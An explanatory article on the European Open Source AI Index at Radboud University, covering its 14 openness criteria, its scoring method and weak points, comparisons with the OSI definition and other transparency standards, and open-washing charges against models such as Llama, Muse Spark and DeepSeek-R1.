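# The European Open Source AI Index and the critique of open-washing

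## What can be open in an AI model, and how the index began

The European Open Source AI Index is a public database of generative AI models, which produce text, images, code, video or sound. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, two language researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen, founded it and maintain it with a small team. For each model, they record what the maker has released and withheld, and grade the model on 14 criteria. Many companies call a model open source after releasing only a fraction of what went into it, which critics call open-washing. The label also has legal value, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from some of its requirements.

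### From software to models

Programmers write software as readable source code, which a computer translates into the program that people run. Software is open source when its licence allows anyone to read this code, change it and pass it on. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, approves licences that meet its standard. In the post that launched the index, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) observe that such licences differ on the finer points of attribution and redistribution, but that most people agree on the core idea.

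A language model has no single text that serves as its source code. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted automatically during training on enormous amounts of text. Nobody writes the weights, and reading them tells an engineer very little about why the model answers as it does. The training code is an ordinary program, but it produces nothing useful without the data. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld write that some people regard the training code as the source, while others hold that the training data is equally crucial. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* discusses the same problem in terms of the "preferred form" people need to study and modify a system, which is clearly the source code for software but is harder to identify for AI.

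Another difference is that almost anyone can turn open-source code into a working program on an ordinary computer, while training a language model takes a data centre. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a mid-sized model that a German consortium trained with federal money in the spring of 2026. Training used about 27 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and about 253,000 hours of processor time, on up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Even if a maker publishes everything, very few people can rebuild the model, although many more can inspect how the maker built it.

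### The parts that a maker can release or withhold

*Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid* (van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues, 2026), a report for civil servants by the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes two main stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in text from web pages, forums, articles and scanned books. This produces the base model, which has a broad command of language but does not consistently answer questions. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers train it further on sample instructions with good responses, or on human judgements of its answers. This produces the end model, which users talk to. Each stage has its own data, code and weights.

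Makers guard the base model's training data more closely than any other part. Outsiders who have this data can look for copyrighted books, private information or gaps in the languages covered. Dingemanse (2024) compares two models labelled open source, BloomZ from the research collaboration BigScience and Llama 3.1 from Meta. BigScience documented its data in great detail, while Meta's technical paper offered little beyond the phrase "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". The Soofi team's disclosure falls between these two. It lists a token count for every source, though the counts for the first two of its three training phases are approximate. It will release the materials for rebuilding the data where licences permit, but will publish only statistics for the texts it licensed commercially.

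Training code includes the code for cleaning the data, training the model and tuning it. It is easy to confuse with the much shorter scripts that run a finished model. BigScience published both, while Meta published only the scripts.

The weights come in two sets, one for the base model and one for the end model, and a maker can release either without the other. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell which base model an end model was built on. The European Open Source AI Index's August 2026 list gives the base model of OpenAI's GPT OSS as "unspecified" and that of MiniMax-M2.5 as "MiniMax-Text-01?", with the question mark in the original.

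Instruction-tuning data deserves separate attention because it shapes how the model responds to users and people often produce it by hand. BigScience used a public collection of prompts called xP3. Meta reported collecting more than a million comparisons in which people followed its guidelines to choose between two answers, but it did not release them.

Documentation can partly stand in for some of this. It includes technical papers, whether or not they are peer-reviewed, as well as model cards and datasheets, which are two standard forms. A model card summarises how a model works and how well it performs, and a datasheet describes how a dataset was created. According to Dingemanse, the BigScience papers provide one of the few scientifically vetted accounts of how much energy such training uses.

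A licence determines what people may do with the parts of a model they receive, and different parts can carry different licences. BigScience released the BloomZ code under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence, but released the weights under a Responsible AI License, which forbids certain uses. Meta wrote its own licence for the Llama weights. Neither model is entirely under OSI-approved licences, even though Dingemanse holds up BloomZ as a well-founded case of open source.

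### Open weights

A model has open weights when anyone can download its weights, whatever else the maker withholds. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI in scientific research, uses the term in this sense and warns that it implies nothing about the training data, how the data was filtered, the code or the licence. Droste and colleagues observe that most capable models are still released this way, and that their makers document the training with little more than a total token count.

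How useful such a release is depends on what someone wants to do with it. People who have a model's weights can train it further on their own material, and they do so all the time; dozens of entries in the index are models that one group built on another's weights. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) therefore overstates the limits on modification when it reports open-source specialists' argument that a trained model alone cannot count as open source, because experts cannot reproduce, analyse or modify its behaviour without the other components. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) distinguishes more accurately between repurposing a model, for which the weights are key, and rebuilding it from scratch, which takes the code and the data. That paper also accepts that developers may have legitimate reasons to withhold components, such as competition or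 privacy, and recommends that they be precise about which ones they share.

The missing parts matter more to scholars. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) argues that any meaningful study of a model involves understanding its training data and procedures, which nobody can recover from the weights.

### The 2023 tracker

Researchers were also the first to feel the lack of open models. Three months after introducing ChatGPT, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would cut off access to Codex, a model it had offered as a free trial since 2021. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) begin *Opening up ChatGPT* with this episode, which they estimate undermined the reproducibility of at least 100 research papers. They based the estimate on a keyword search of a computational linguistics archive. The same search term returned more than 800 entries on Google Scholar, though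 a paper can mention a model without depending on it.

Downloadable weights alone would have protected those researchers, since no company can switch off a copy on someone else's disk. But the authors also wrote that closed systems let companies hide exploitative labour practices, threats to privacy and murky copyright situations. An outsider needs the data to examine any of these.

For their survey they looked for systems built like ChatGPT, with a large language model and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this form of instruction tuning, people's judgements of the model's answers guide its training. A project also had to aim at openness. This excluded Google's Bard, which was as closed as ChatGPT, and Microsoft's Bing, which passed questions on to OpenAI's model. They chose 15 projects and graded each as open, partly open or closed on 13 features, including training data, weights,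 licence and ease of access.

All 15 turned out to be considerably more open than ChatGPT. BigScience's model and Open Assistant, a volunteer project of the non-profit LAION, came out on top. But three weaknesses kept recurring:

- Many projects built on somebody else's base model and so inherited undocumented training data, often scraped from the web and of dubious legality.
- At best half of the projects shared their instruction-tuning data, a serious handicap for small research teams that cannot pay for such data themselves.
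- Not one of the systems had a peer-reviewed paper behind it. Most makers had followed what the authors call the corporate "release by blog post" model.

Inherited data also caused licence problems. Baize, a dataset of conversations that ChatGPT held with itself, was released for research only. According to Liesenfeld and colleagues, several popular models nevertheless used Baize material, including the Falcon family, which the Technology Innovation Institute advertised as ready for commercial use. Users could not have learned of the conflict from Falcon's announcement alone.

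The survey describes a young field as it stood in June 2023, and parts of it were soon out of date. By October 2024, Dingemanse could point to several peer-reviewed papers on BloomZ. Remarks by Droste and colleagues three years after the survey suggest that its complaint about undocumented data has held up better.

### From tracker to index

Alongside the paper, the authors kept an online table, also called "Opening up ChatGPT", which went public in July 2023. It soon covered more than 50 models from over 25 providers, and by then it had become hard to use. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld acknowledged that not everyone likes very large tables, and that visitors often wanted something narrower, such as a model suitable for teaching or a comparison of two systems. To meet that demand, they launched the European Open Source AI Index on 24 February 2025, with search, filters and side-by-side comparison.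 It grades models on 14 criteria, one more than the original survey.

The European Open Source AI Index is based at Radboud University's Centre of Language and Speech Technology. Besides the founders, its team page lists Dick Blankvoort, a Radboud student, Nityaa Kalra, Adem Kaya and Ada Lopez, who co-authored the 2023 paper. The Dutch Research Council funded that paper through a grant to Dingemanse, and both the council and Radboud's Centre for Language Studies support the index. The site lists no EU institution as a supporter, despite the word "European" in the index's name.

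The European Open Source AI Index keeps its data in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, with one file for each system. Each grade has room for a link to the evidence and a note explaining the reasoning, and anyone may reuse the data with attribution. Outsiders can propose new models or corrections, and under the index's *Contribution Guidelines* they should cover every criterion and give sources for their choices. In practice, the staff do most of this work. In one snapshot of the repository's history, only Dingemanse, Blankvoort and Liesenfeld had submitted changes to the files. Everyone else listed had only opened issues, which are requests or error reports.

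The team also writes guides, including one on language models for education, and news posts that examine single models in depth. The posts run from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, a month before the index's formal launch, to Mistral 3 that December. The index's predecessor began with chatbots, but users of the index can now also filter for image, code, video and audio models.

In April 2025 the team added three performance classes to the index, so that visitors need not follow benchmark scores that change with every release (Kalra, 2025). "Latest" is a small set of top models, which the team picks by consulting a range of popular benchmarks and revises from time to time. "Full" covers capable general-purpose models that do not lead the field, and "Limited" covers small specialised models and old ones. The classes do not affect the openness grades, but visitors can filter by them to see how open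 the strongest models are.

### Which models get in

The European Open Source AI Index includes any instruction-tuned generative system that the responsible organisation describes or markets as "open" or "open source", according to its *Main database of generative AI systems*. It therefore includes GPT OSS but not ChatGPT. The lowest-ranked model has the weakest claim to openness among those marketed as open, but many models outside the index are more closed. The team normally grades the largest model in the latest version of a model family.

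The index leaves out some models that are called open. Blankvoort (2025) explains that the team excludes models that add little to an existing one. These are models that mainly demonstrate a new dataset, adaptations to different hardware, and merges, which combine two finished models and which, as far as the team can tell, developers have used mostly to climb leaderboards. These exclusions involve judgement, and the team is not completely consistent. Blankvoort gives the Airoboros models as an example of models that mainly demonstrate a dataset, yet Airoboros has an entry in the current list. BERT, a Google model from 2018 that never underwent instruction tuning, also has an entry.

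The list dated 27 August 2026 contains 123 entries, up from 99 text models on the home page in July 2025. It excludes image and video generators, which the site keeps under separate filters, so the full database is larger.

### Use by others

In *MusGO*, Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues (2025), researchers in Barcelona, adapted the method to music. They started from the 14 criteria, dropped those that concern instruction tuning, and surveyed music computing researchers about the remaining 11. Of the 110 respondents, 79 percent fully agreed with the proposed standard for open weights, but only 39 percent fully agreed with the one for an API, a channel through which other programs can use the model. The team then split its revised list into eight essential categories and five desirable ones. The respondents were mostly male academics in Europe and North America, so musicians and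 rights holders might have divided the categories differently. Of the 16 music models the team graded, only Stable Audio Open had fully open training data. Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) write in a news post, also titled *MusGO*, that the project's results helped them double the index's coverage of audio models.

Official interest has come mainly from the Dutch government. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations commissioned TNO's *Open and European language models* (2026), which proposes the index and the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework as tools for establishing how open a model is, according to Digital Government's *Exploration of open and European language models in government* (2026). TNO's report condenses the two into five levels, of which closed source, open weights and fully open are the most common. This is much coarser than 14 separate grades, though probably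 easier for a purchasing department to use. The report is advice for now, and the government intends to use it in further policy on generative AI. The index's home page also lists an appearance in *Governing AI for humanity*, a report by a United Nations advisory body, but a mention is weaker evidence of use than TNO's proposal.

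## How the index grades openness

The index's grading method is based on the argument in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) that openness is composite and gradient. It is composite because a maker can release some parts of a system while withholding others, and gradient because each part can be more or less open. In the index's launch post, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld compare this to the World Press Freedom Index, which combines separate measures of countries' politics, culture and law into a single ranking.

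The 2024 paper shows that how open a model looks depends heavily on the test. Almost half of the text generators surveyed look open if the only test is whether people can download the weights, but only a handful do if the test is how openly the makers handled instruction tuning. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer the easier test, and the authors count judgements based on a single feature among the most effective methods of open-washing.

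The authors do not insist that makers publish everything. They see room for what they call meaningful openness between sharing every component and sharing only the weights, which they call "homeopathic openness". In their view, many companies dismiss sharing everything as unrealistic and then present sharing only the weights as the only option left. The authors also recognise that a regulator may need a plain yes or no, and suggest that a cutoff on the graded scale could provide it.

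### The 14 criteria

The criteria fall into three groups:

- Availability (five criteria): the base model's training data, the end model's training data, the base model's weights, the end model's weights, and the training code.
- Documentation (six criteria): documentation of the code, a description of the hardware and training setup, a preprint (a paper in a public archive, usually before peer review), a peer-reviewed paper, a model card, and a datasheet.
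- Access (three criteria): a software package, an API, and the licence.

Graders mark each criterion open, partial or closed, using definitions from the guidelines in the European Open Source AI Index's *main-database*. The base model's data is open if outsiders can inspect or obtain all the data sources, partial if they can do so for some, and closed otherwise. The peer-reviewed paper criterion is open only if the publications cover all major parts of the system, including data processing, training and tuning. The package criterion is open only if there is a release on a software repository such as the Python Package Index, while code or a web interface without a versioned package counts as partial.

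These tests measure what makers disclose, so a maker can earn full marks for disclosing something unwelcome. For example, the 2024 version for image generators replaced the two instruction-tuning criteria with watermarking (hidden marks that identify an image as synthetic) and prompt moderation (filters on what users can request). A maker that openly stated it used no watermark got the top grade, while one that left this unclear lost points.

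The number of criteria has varied. The launch post mentions 15 features, and most other pages on the site give 14. In August 2026, the index's list had filters for only 12, with none for the package or the API. It is unclear whether those two still count towards the ranking. If they do not, documentation makes up half the criteria.

### From evidence to score

For the 2024 survey, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse searched the web for systems that their makers advertised as open source, and graded each one using only what its maker had published. Under their procedure, anyone can propose a grade, with a link to evidence such as official documentation, a preprint or source code. A domain expert reviews each proposal before publication. The European Open Source AI Index still separates proposing grades from reviewing them, and its maintainers can ask for changes before accepting a proposal.

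The index relies on makers' own publications, which keeps out rumour and gives every grade a source that readers can check. But each grade therefore reflects the maker's account, which may be wrong. In *Assessing data transparency*, Blankvoort (2026) warns that many models train on openly licensed datasets that nevertheless contain copyrighted material, and that a rigorous assessment must check a dataset's licensing claims.

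The 2024 paper turned the grades into a score by giving 1 point for open, 0.5 for partial and 0 for closed, with all criteria weighted equally. On this scale, BLOOMZ scored 12 of 14 points in the older tracker, and OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), scored 12.5.

Under equal weighting, two models can get the same score even if only one of them is open about its data. Suppose a hypothetical model is open on two criteria, partial on five and closed on seven, including both data criteria. It earns 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 points out of 14, or 32 percent. A second model with the same number of grades at each level also scores 32 percent, but its two open criteria are the data criteria. If a user who cares about data triples the weight of those two criteria, the maximum rises to 18 points. The first model still has 4.5 points, so its score falls to 25 percent, while the second now has 8.5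 points, or 47 percent.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse chose equal weights for simplicity and transparency, and they suggest heavier weights for data or instruction tuning where those matter most. They also predict that companies will lobby to give the most weight to the criteria that are easiest to meet. The index still ranks models and offers their scores for download. Its list and grading guidelines don't give the formula, but the 2024 rule may still apply.

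### BLOOMZ and Llama 2

The 2024 paper demonstrates the method on two models whose makers both called them open source, BigScience's BLOOMZ and Meta's Llama 2. The largest differences are that BigScience was more open about its training data and code, which also affects several other criteria. Meta could not earn credit for documenting source code it had not released, and only BigScience provided a datasheet. Meta published a model card, but it contained minimal detail and nothing about the training data.

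BLOOMZ and Meta's model differ less in the openness of their weights. Anyone could download BLOOMZ's weights, while Meta required a consent form for its base model and an access request for the tuned one. Meta also described its model's architecture, but in less detail than BigScience did, and the information was scattered across company websites and a preprint.

On access, neither maker offered a software package. BLOOMZ was available through the API of Petals, a service for running large models, while Llama's API required a sign-up form that the authors call "privacy-defying". Later that year, Dingemanse wrote in a guide to Llama 3.1 that both models were available through various APIs.

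The licences for BLOOMZ and Llama need closer reading because both are meant to prevent harmful uses. The Responsible AI License on BLOOMZ's weights forbids generating content without clearly stating that a machine produced it. Meta's licence forbids only presenting Llama's output as human writing. Someone who publishes generated text with no label would therefore break the BLOOMZ rule but arguably not Meta's, which the authors consider a much lower bar.

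They conclude that only BLOOMZ can substantially claim to be open source and that Llama 2 is "at best open weights", a verdict they extend to Llama 3. The comparison is an easy case for the method because BLOOMZ scores higher on almost every criterion where the two differ and would rank higher under any reasonable weighting. It is a weaker test of how the score handles models with different strengths.

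### Weak points in the method

Documentation accounts for six of the 14 criteria, more than either of the other groups. A preprint and a peer-reviewed paper count separately, so a team that publishes its work in both forms can earn as many points as one that discloses both sets of training data. This suits researchers, who benefit from vetted descriptions, but a software developer who wants to adapt a model may care little about peer review, and a company can release useful code and data without submitting a paper to a journal. According to Kalra and Dingemanse, the music researchers in the MusGO survey considered open code, weights and documentation more essential than some other features.

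Training data matters more to the score than its two criteria suggest, because the tests for the preprint, the peer-reviewed paper, the datasheet and the licence also refer to data. If those tests are applied literally, a maker that discloses nothing about its data can get at most a partial grade on each of the four. It therefore loses at least four of the 14 points, two on the data criteria and two on the others. Where a model has no separate base model, the guidelines also copy the end model's grades for data and weights to the base model's criteria, so a single release counts twice.

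It is unknown how often two people grading independently would assign the same grades. Researchers who classify material by judgement often measure this kind of agreement, but the 2024 paper gives no such figure. The tests leave room for disagreement about when a model card is "comprehensive" or a datasheet only "partial". Expert review offers some protection, but nearly all changes to the database come from three members of the team, so contributor and reviewer have often been close colleagues. Outsiders can use the published links and notes to challenge any individual grade.

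The authors are frank about the training data. They call their assessment of it "relatively superficial" and give several reasons:

- Even the most open makers in the survey described their data instead of sharing it directly, sometimes because of licensing restrictions.
- The descriptions often gave little detail about how the makers had processed the data or fed it into training.
- Developers combine and edit enormous datasets in ways that are hard to retrace, and some train in many steps or on data from users' conversations.

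Blankvoort's guide separates four kinds of data disclosure: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. A list of sources mainly helps people who want to check rights, while replication depends more on the filtering method. The index accepts any one of the four as satisfactory, so Blankvoort advises readers to check whether an "open-data" model is open enough for their purpose. The guide is stricter about models that have been fine-tuned several times, whose developers must disclose the data for every step.

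The tests have also changed. In 2024, a model could earn the top grade for licensing with either OSI-approved or responsible-AI licences. The paper suggested that responsible-AI licences might suit any system above the AI Act's lowest risk category. The later guidelines accept only OSI-approved licences, which must cover all the data sources and training code. BLOOMZ's mix of licences meets only the old standard. Hardly any model trained on web text could meet the new standard, since the owners of web pages have not released them on such terms.

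The test for the base model's weights has become easier. In 2024, the top grade required an open training procedure as well as shared weights, but the later guidelines require only shared weights. A model with open weights and a secret training procedure can therefore gain half a point even if its maker changes nothing, so scores from 2024 are not directly comparable with recent ones.

### What other standards ask about training data

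Several organisations have drawn up their own standards for AI openness or transparency. The OSI published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts models into three classes. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, launched an openness index in December 2025. These standards differ most clearly in how they treat training data.

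| Standard | Form of the result | Data disclosure needed for the best result |
|---|---|---|
| European Open Source AI Index | Three grades, separately for base and end model | Any one of four kinds, from a list of sources to the full dataset |
| OSI definition | Pass or fail | Enough information for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system |
| Model Openness Framework | Three classes | The datasets themselves, for the top class |
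| Stanford's transparency index | Points for each company | Answers to a series of specific questions |
| Artificial Analysis' openness index | 0 to 100 | All data shared, with no meaningful limits on its use |

The OSI's data rule caused the most argument. As Kluwer Copyright Blog explains, the definition requires the complete source code for training and running the system, but only detailed information about the data. The OSI reasons that the law often lets developers train on material they may not republish, and that privacy rules protect data such as medical records. Requiring developers to publish all their training data would limit open source AI to the few models trained entirely on shareable material. In *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, a report written in partnership with the OSI, Tarkowski (2025) suggests "data commons", shared collections that a community governs by agreed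 rules, as a possible solution.

Critics replied that "information" could mean very little. In *The OSAID requires training data to be shared*, a thread on the OSI's forum, one participant pointed out that the checklist in a late draft of the definition required at least one of several data components. In practice, a maker could meet it with a data card, a short document describing a dataset. The Open Source Initiative has also published a version of the checklist that requires makers to satisfy the definition itself. That closes the loophole on paper, though someone still has to judge whether the information is detailed enough. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* acknowledges the controversy over data but considers the definition an essential step towards a shared understanding of the term.

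Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wrote their paper before the OSI had finished its definition of open source AI. They complained that efforts to define the term focused too strongly on licences, but this criticism fits the final definition less well, since it also has requirements for code and data. They consider full disclosure of data the key to meaningful openness, but accept that assessors should examine some datasets privately, such as those that may contain images of child abuse. Their index also gives credit for a list of data sources alone, which would rarely be enough to build an equivalent system. On this point the index may be more lenient than the OSI definition, even though the index's founders argue for more disclosure.

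The Model Openness Framework sorts models into classes instead of setting a single threshold. Its lowest class requires a data card, and only its highest class, Open Science, requires the datasets. This resembles the index's gradient approach, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse note that the framework uses many of the same dimensions. But the framework's classes are cumulative, so a peer-reviewed paper cannot make up for missing datasets.

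Stanford's index scores companies on narrower questions. In the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the French company Mistral zero points on how it acquires data, citing the company's statement that "We do not communicate on our training datasets". The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information about the data for either stage of training. Two quite different methods thus give the same result where a company discloses nothing. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had criticised the first edition of Stanford's index for not opening its individual data points to scrutiny. The Mistral report gives the reason and source for its score, which answers at least part of that complaint.

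The newest of these standards, Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology*, gives data much more weight than the European index does. A model can earn up to 18 points, which the company converts to a scale of 100. Six of those points concern data, compared with two of 14 criteria in the European index. Up to three depend on how much data the maker discloses and up to three on the terms of use, each averaged over the base model's training and the later tuning. Partial detail about sources earns one of the three disclosure points, and only sharing all the data earns all three. Licensing terms also count for far more than in the European index, and peer review earns nothing.

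Despite these differences, the two rankings have similar leaders. Artificial Analysis (2025) put OLMo first at launch with a score of 89, or 16 of the 18 points, and in its later results the Swiss model Apertus tied with OLMo. Both models are also in the top four of the European index's August 2026 list. This agreement supports the ranking of the most open models, which do well on almost any criterion. The choice of weights matters more in the middle of the table, where makers have released different parts of their models.

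The two companies' and universities' indices also add up points, so strength in one area can offset weakness in another. The OSI definition doesn't allow this, because its checklist requires training code, model architecture and weights, and no amount of documentation can replace them. The approaches lead to different kinds of answer for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with open weights. In the OSI forum's thread *DeepSeek-R1*, one participant states that it is not open source AI, while a member of the index's team places it "somewhere in the middle of the pack".

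## The charge of open-washing and the models it is made against

"Open-washing" means claiming openness that a maker's disclosures do not support. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse did not coin the word. For its use in AI, they cite *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper in which David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued that companies often use "open" more as marketing than as a technical description. In their own 2024 paper, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse turned this general criticism into a charge that outsiders can check model by model.

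### The argument

The charge has four steps:

1. A company calls its model open source.
2. People who hear this expect that outsiders can inspect the model, find out how the company made it, and build on it.
3. The company releases little beyond the weights, which the authors call the most inscrutable part of the system.
4. The company gains a reputation for transparency anyway, and avoids the scientific scrutiny and legal exposure that a fuller release would bring.

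The authors conclude that the label is misleading and harmful. Smaller and more open projects find it harder to attract funding, researchers cannot tinker with models that companies advertise as open, and the public gets impressive products that come with no explanation.

Much of this happens through the "release by blogpost" that the 2023 survey had already criticised. Most of the open models of the preceding year first appeared in a blog post or press release, usually with a table comparing their benchmark scores with those of selected competitors. The authors object that such tables look scientific but bypass peer review, and that companies can pick the comparisons that flatter them. They call the practice "little more than pseudoscience". That seems too harsh for a model with open weights, since anyone with the hardware can rerun the benchmarks. But outsiders can't easily tell whether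 the test questions were in the training data unless that data is released.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also compare open source AI to fair trade coffee. Fair trade began as a grassroots movement to get farmers and labourers better terms, and within a decade Starbucks and Nestlé had adopted it as a marketing tool. The paper quotes the sociologist Daniel Jaffee, who found that companies co-opt such movements mainly by weakening their standards. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expect the same in AI if openness is judged by the licence alone, because a company could then release its weights under an approved licence and disclose nothing else. The analogy shows how a label can lose its meaning, but it is not evidence that this has happened to open source AI.

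The paper's own evidence is strongest for the first and third steps. It quotes the claims of Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and others, and its grades document what each of them released. For the second step, the authors can point to decades of software practice, but they did not ask people what they understood "open source" to mean. For the reputation in the fourth step, they cite headlines from *Wired* and *Fortune* that repeated Meta's description of Llama 3. The headlines show that the claim spread, but not how much Meta gained.

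The paper says that Meta worded its description of Llama 2's data to minimise legal exposure, but cites no internal document or company statement as evidence of that motive. The inference is plausible, since writers had sued Meta over Llama's training data in 2023, though ordinary commercial secrecy would also explain the wording.

Their claims about the harm to smaller projects also go beyond their evidence. The survey has no data on funding. It did find that some smaller developers had stopped building their own models and were using Meta's or Mistral's instead, inheriting the gaps in those models' documentation. But open weights can help open projects too. Ai2, the maker of OLMo, built another model, Tülu, on Llama 3.1. In the European Open Source AI Index's August 2026 list, Tülu is 33rd and Llama 3.1 is 89th.

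### What the 2024 survey found

The survey covered 40 text generators and six image generators that their makers described as open, and included OpenAI's closed ChatGPT and DALL-E for comparison. OLMo, BLOOMZ and LLM360's AmberChat came close to full openness. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators shared little or nothing beyond their weights, and some were barely more open than ChatGPT. Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral all had models in the lower ranks, as did many developers who had built on those models.

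The survey covers systems that their makers described as open. This sample was right for testing those claims, but it cannot be used to judge how open AI models are in general.

Among the image generators, Stable Diffusion stood out as very open. Stability AI, Runway and a research group at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich developed it, and some of the other systems in the survey were adaptations of it. Because it was open, researchers could examine its training images, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for DALL-E, and they found pornography, misogynistic material and possible copyright problems.

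The authors suspect that audits like these made developers of image generators more careful. Many of these developers had chosen Responsible AI Licenses like the one on BLOOMZ's weights, while text generators more often came with Apache 2.0 or similar licences. The authors also suggest that developers of image generators may have been more careful because copyright violations are easier to spot in images than in text.

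### The ranking in August 2026

YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, ranked first among the 123 entries on the August 2026 list, followed by Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo. DeepSeek-R1 was 66th, Llama 4 was 86th, Mistral Large 3 was 96th, and Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, was last.

The exact positions mean little. The list contains long runs in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that the site sorts tied entries that way. Mistral Large 3 is in a run of 12 such entries, from XVERSE down to BitNet, so under another name it might have ranked anywhere from 90th to 101st. Small changes in the grades can also move a model many places. Between the April and August lists, DeepSeek V3.2 dropped from 53rd to 74th, and Fietje, a small Dutch model, rose from 41st to 18th.

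The 2024 finding about large companies now needs qualifying. Meta's speech recognition system Omnilingual ASR and its small language model MobileLLM rank 16th and 17th in the index. OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper is 20th, and Google's older T5 is 21st. The same companies' better-known chat models rank much lower. OpenAI's GPT OSS is 61st and Google's Gemma is 83rd. Large companies evidently can document a model well, but they do so more often for small, specialised or old models than for those that compete with other companies' best.

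Even models that rank high in the European Open Source AI Index can be accused of open-washing. The index's *News overview* lists a post that calls Google's BERT the "original sin" of open-washing, and another that faults the German project OpenGPT-X for falling short of its own claims. BERT ranks 31st and OpenGPT-X's Teuken ranks 23rd. Open-washing means claiming more openness than a model has, so the charge can apply to a fairly open model but not to a closed one that nobody calls open.

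### Llama

Meta introduced Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source large language model" and used almost the same words for Llama 3. The OSI objected in 2023 that Llama 2's licence was not open source, because it restricted commercial use by some companies and prohibited use for certain purposes.

Later licences kept such limits. Llama 4 is free for companies with up to 700 million monthly users, and larger ones need Meta's permission, according to rgb.ir's *What Meta builds*. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* reports that the licence also withholds its rights from European companies and individuals. An open-source software licence may not discriminate between users in this way.

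In September 2025, the European Open Source AI Index's entry for Llama 4 listed problems beyond the licence. To get the weights, people had to accept Meta's terms and provide a large amount of personal information. Meta published code for running the model but not for training it, and said only that the instruction-tuning data met high quality standards. The graders did find that the model card contained the necessary information.

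Meta disclosed somewhat more about the base model's data than it had for Llama 2. It mentioned public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta's assistant, but did not name the public datasets. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta zero points on that question.

When the OSI published its definition of open source AI in October 2024, a Meta spokeswoman told The Verge that the company disagreed with it, that no single definition existed, and that earlier ones did not capture the complexity of current models. Meta also told TechCrunch that its licence terms were guardrails against harmful uses, and that it was being cautious about describing its training data while the relevant laws were still changing.

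The first reply is somewhat persuasive on training data, where even advocates of openness disagree about how much a maker must share. It does not justify the licence's cap on users or its exclusion of Europeans. Those terms have nothing to do with the complexity of language models and would also disqualify ordinary software, such as a word processor, from being open source.

Meta's caution about data reflects a wider objection, which also shaped the OSI definition, that the law makes releasing training data impractical. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that opening up data can bring commercial risk and legal exposure. The objection is good against a demand for the full dataset but weaker against a demand for a list of sources, which the index accepts and which doesn't require copying anyone's work. A list could still help rights holders to sue, and a company may well prefer not to publish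 one for that reason. But outsiders would need that information to judge the model, so a company that withholds it has a poor claim to be credited with transparency.

Llama is no longer Meta's main line of models. Its successor, Muse Spark, was at first available only as a closed model. Meta's policy then shifted within a few months:

- In August 2026 Meta announced that it would release weights again. Sunil (2026), in *Meta to release new AI model's weights*, reported this under a headline that said Mark Zuckerberg was doubling down on "open source".
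- In early September it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would release the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.
- On 15 October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) uses "open-weight", the term critics had wanted Meta to use for Llama. The August headline suggests that journalists may keep saying "open source" even when a company chooses its words more carefully.

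Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and said the model met the thresholds of its internal risk framework. Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

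Safety is also a common objection to full openness. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse are mostly dismissive of it and suspect that companies use it to hide present harms and avoid liability, but they concede that both full openness and open systems can cause harm. Safety is a reason to keep Muse Wonder's weights private, because once people have downloaded weights, the maker can't take them back and users can train away the safeguards. It is a weak reason to publish a model's weights but conceal where its data came from, unless the data itself is dangerous or private. The audits of Stable Diffusion's training images support disclosing data, since researchers found the harmful material only because they could inspect the images.

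### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and prominently described it as open source. Within days Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) published an assessment, which took the model part by part:

| Part | What they found in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Training data | Undisclosed for both stages. An earlier DeepSeek paper pointed to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the main source |
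| Weights | Published for both the base model and the end model |
| Code | Little beyond code for loading and compressing the base model |
| Technical reports | More detailed than those of several other makers, but not peer-reviewed |
| Model card and datasheet | A model card without risks, limitations or biases, and no datasheet |
| Access | An API, an app, and support in widely used software packages |
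| Licence | The standard MIT licence for part of the code, and DeepSeek's own licence for the weights |

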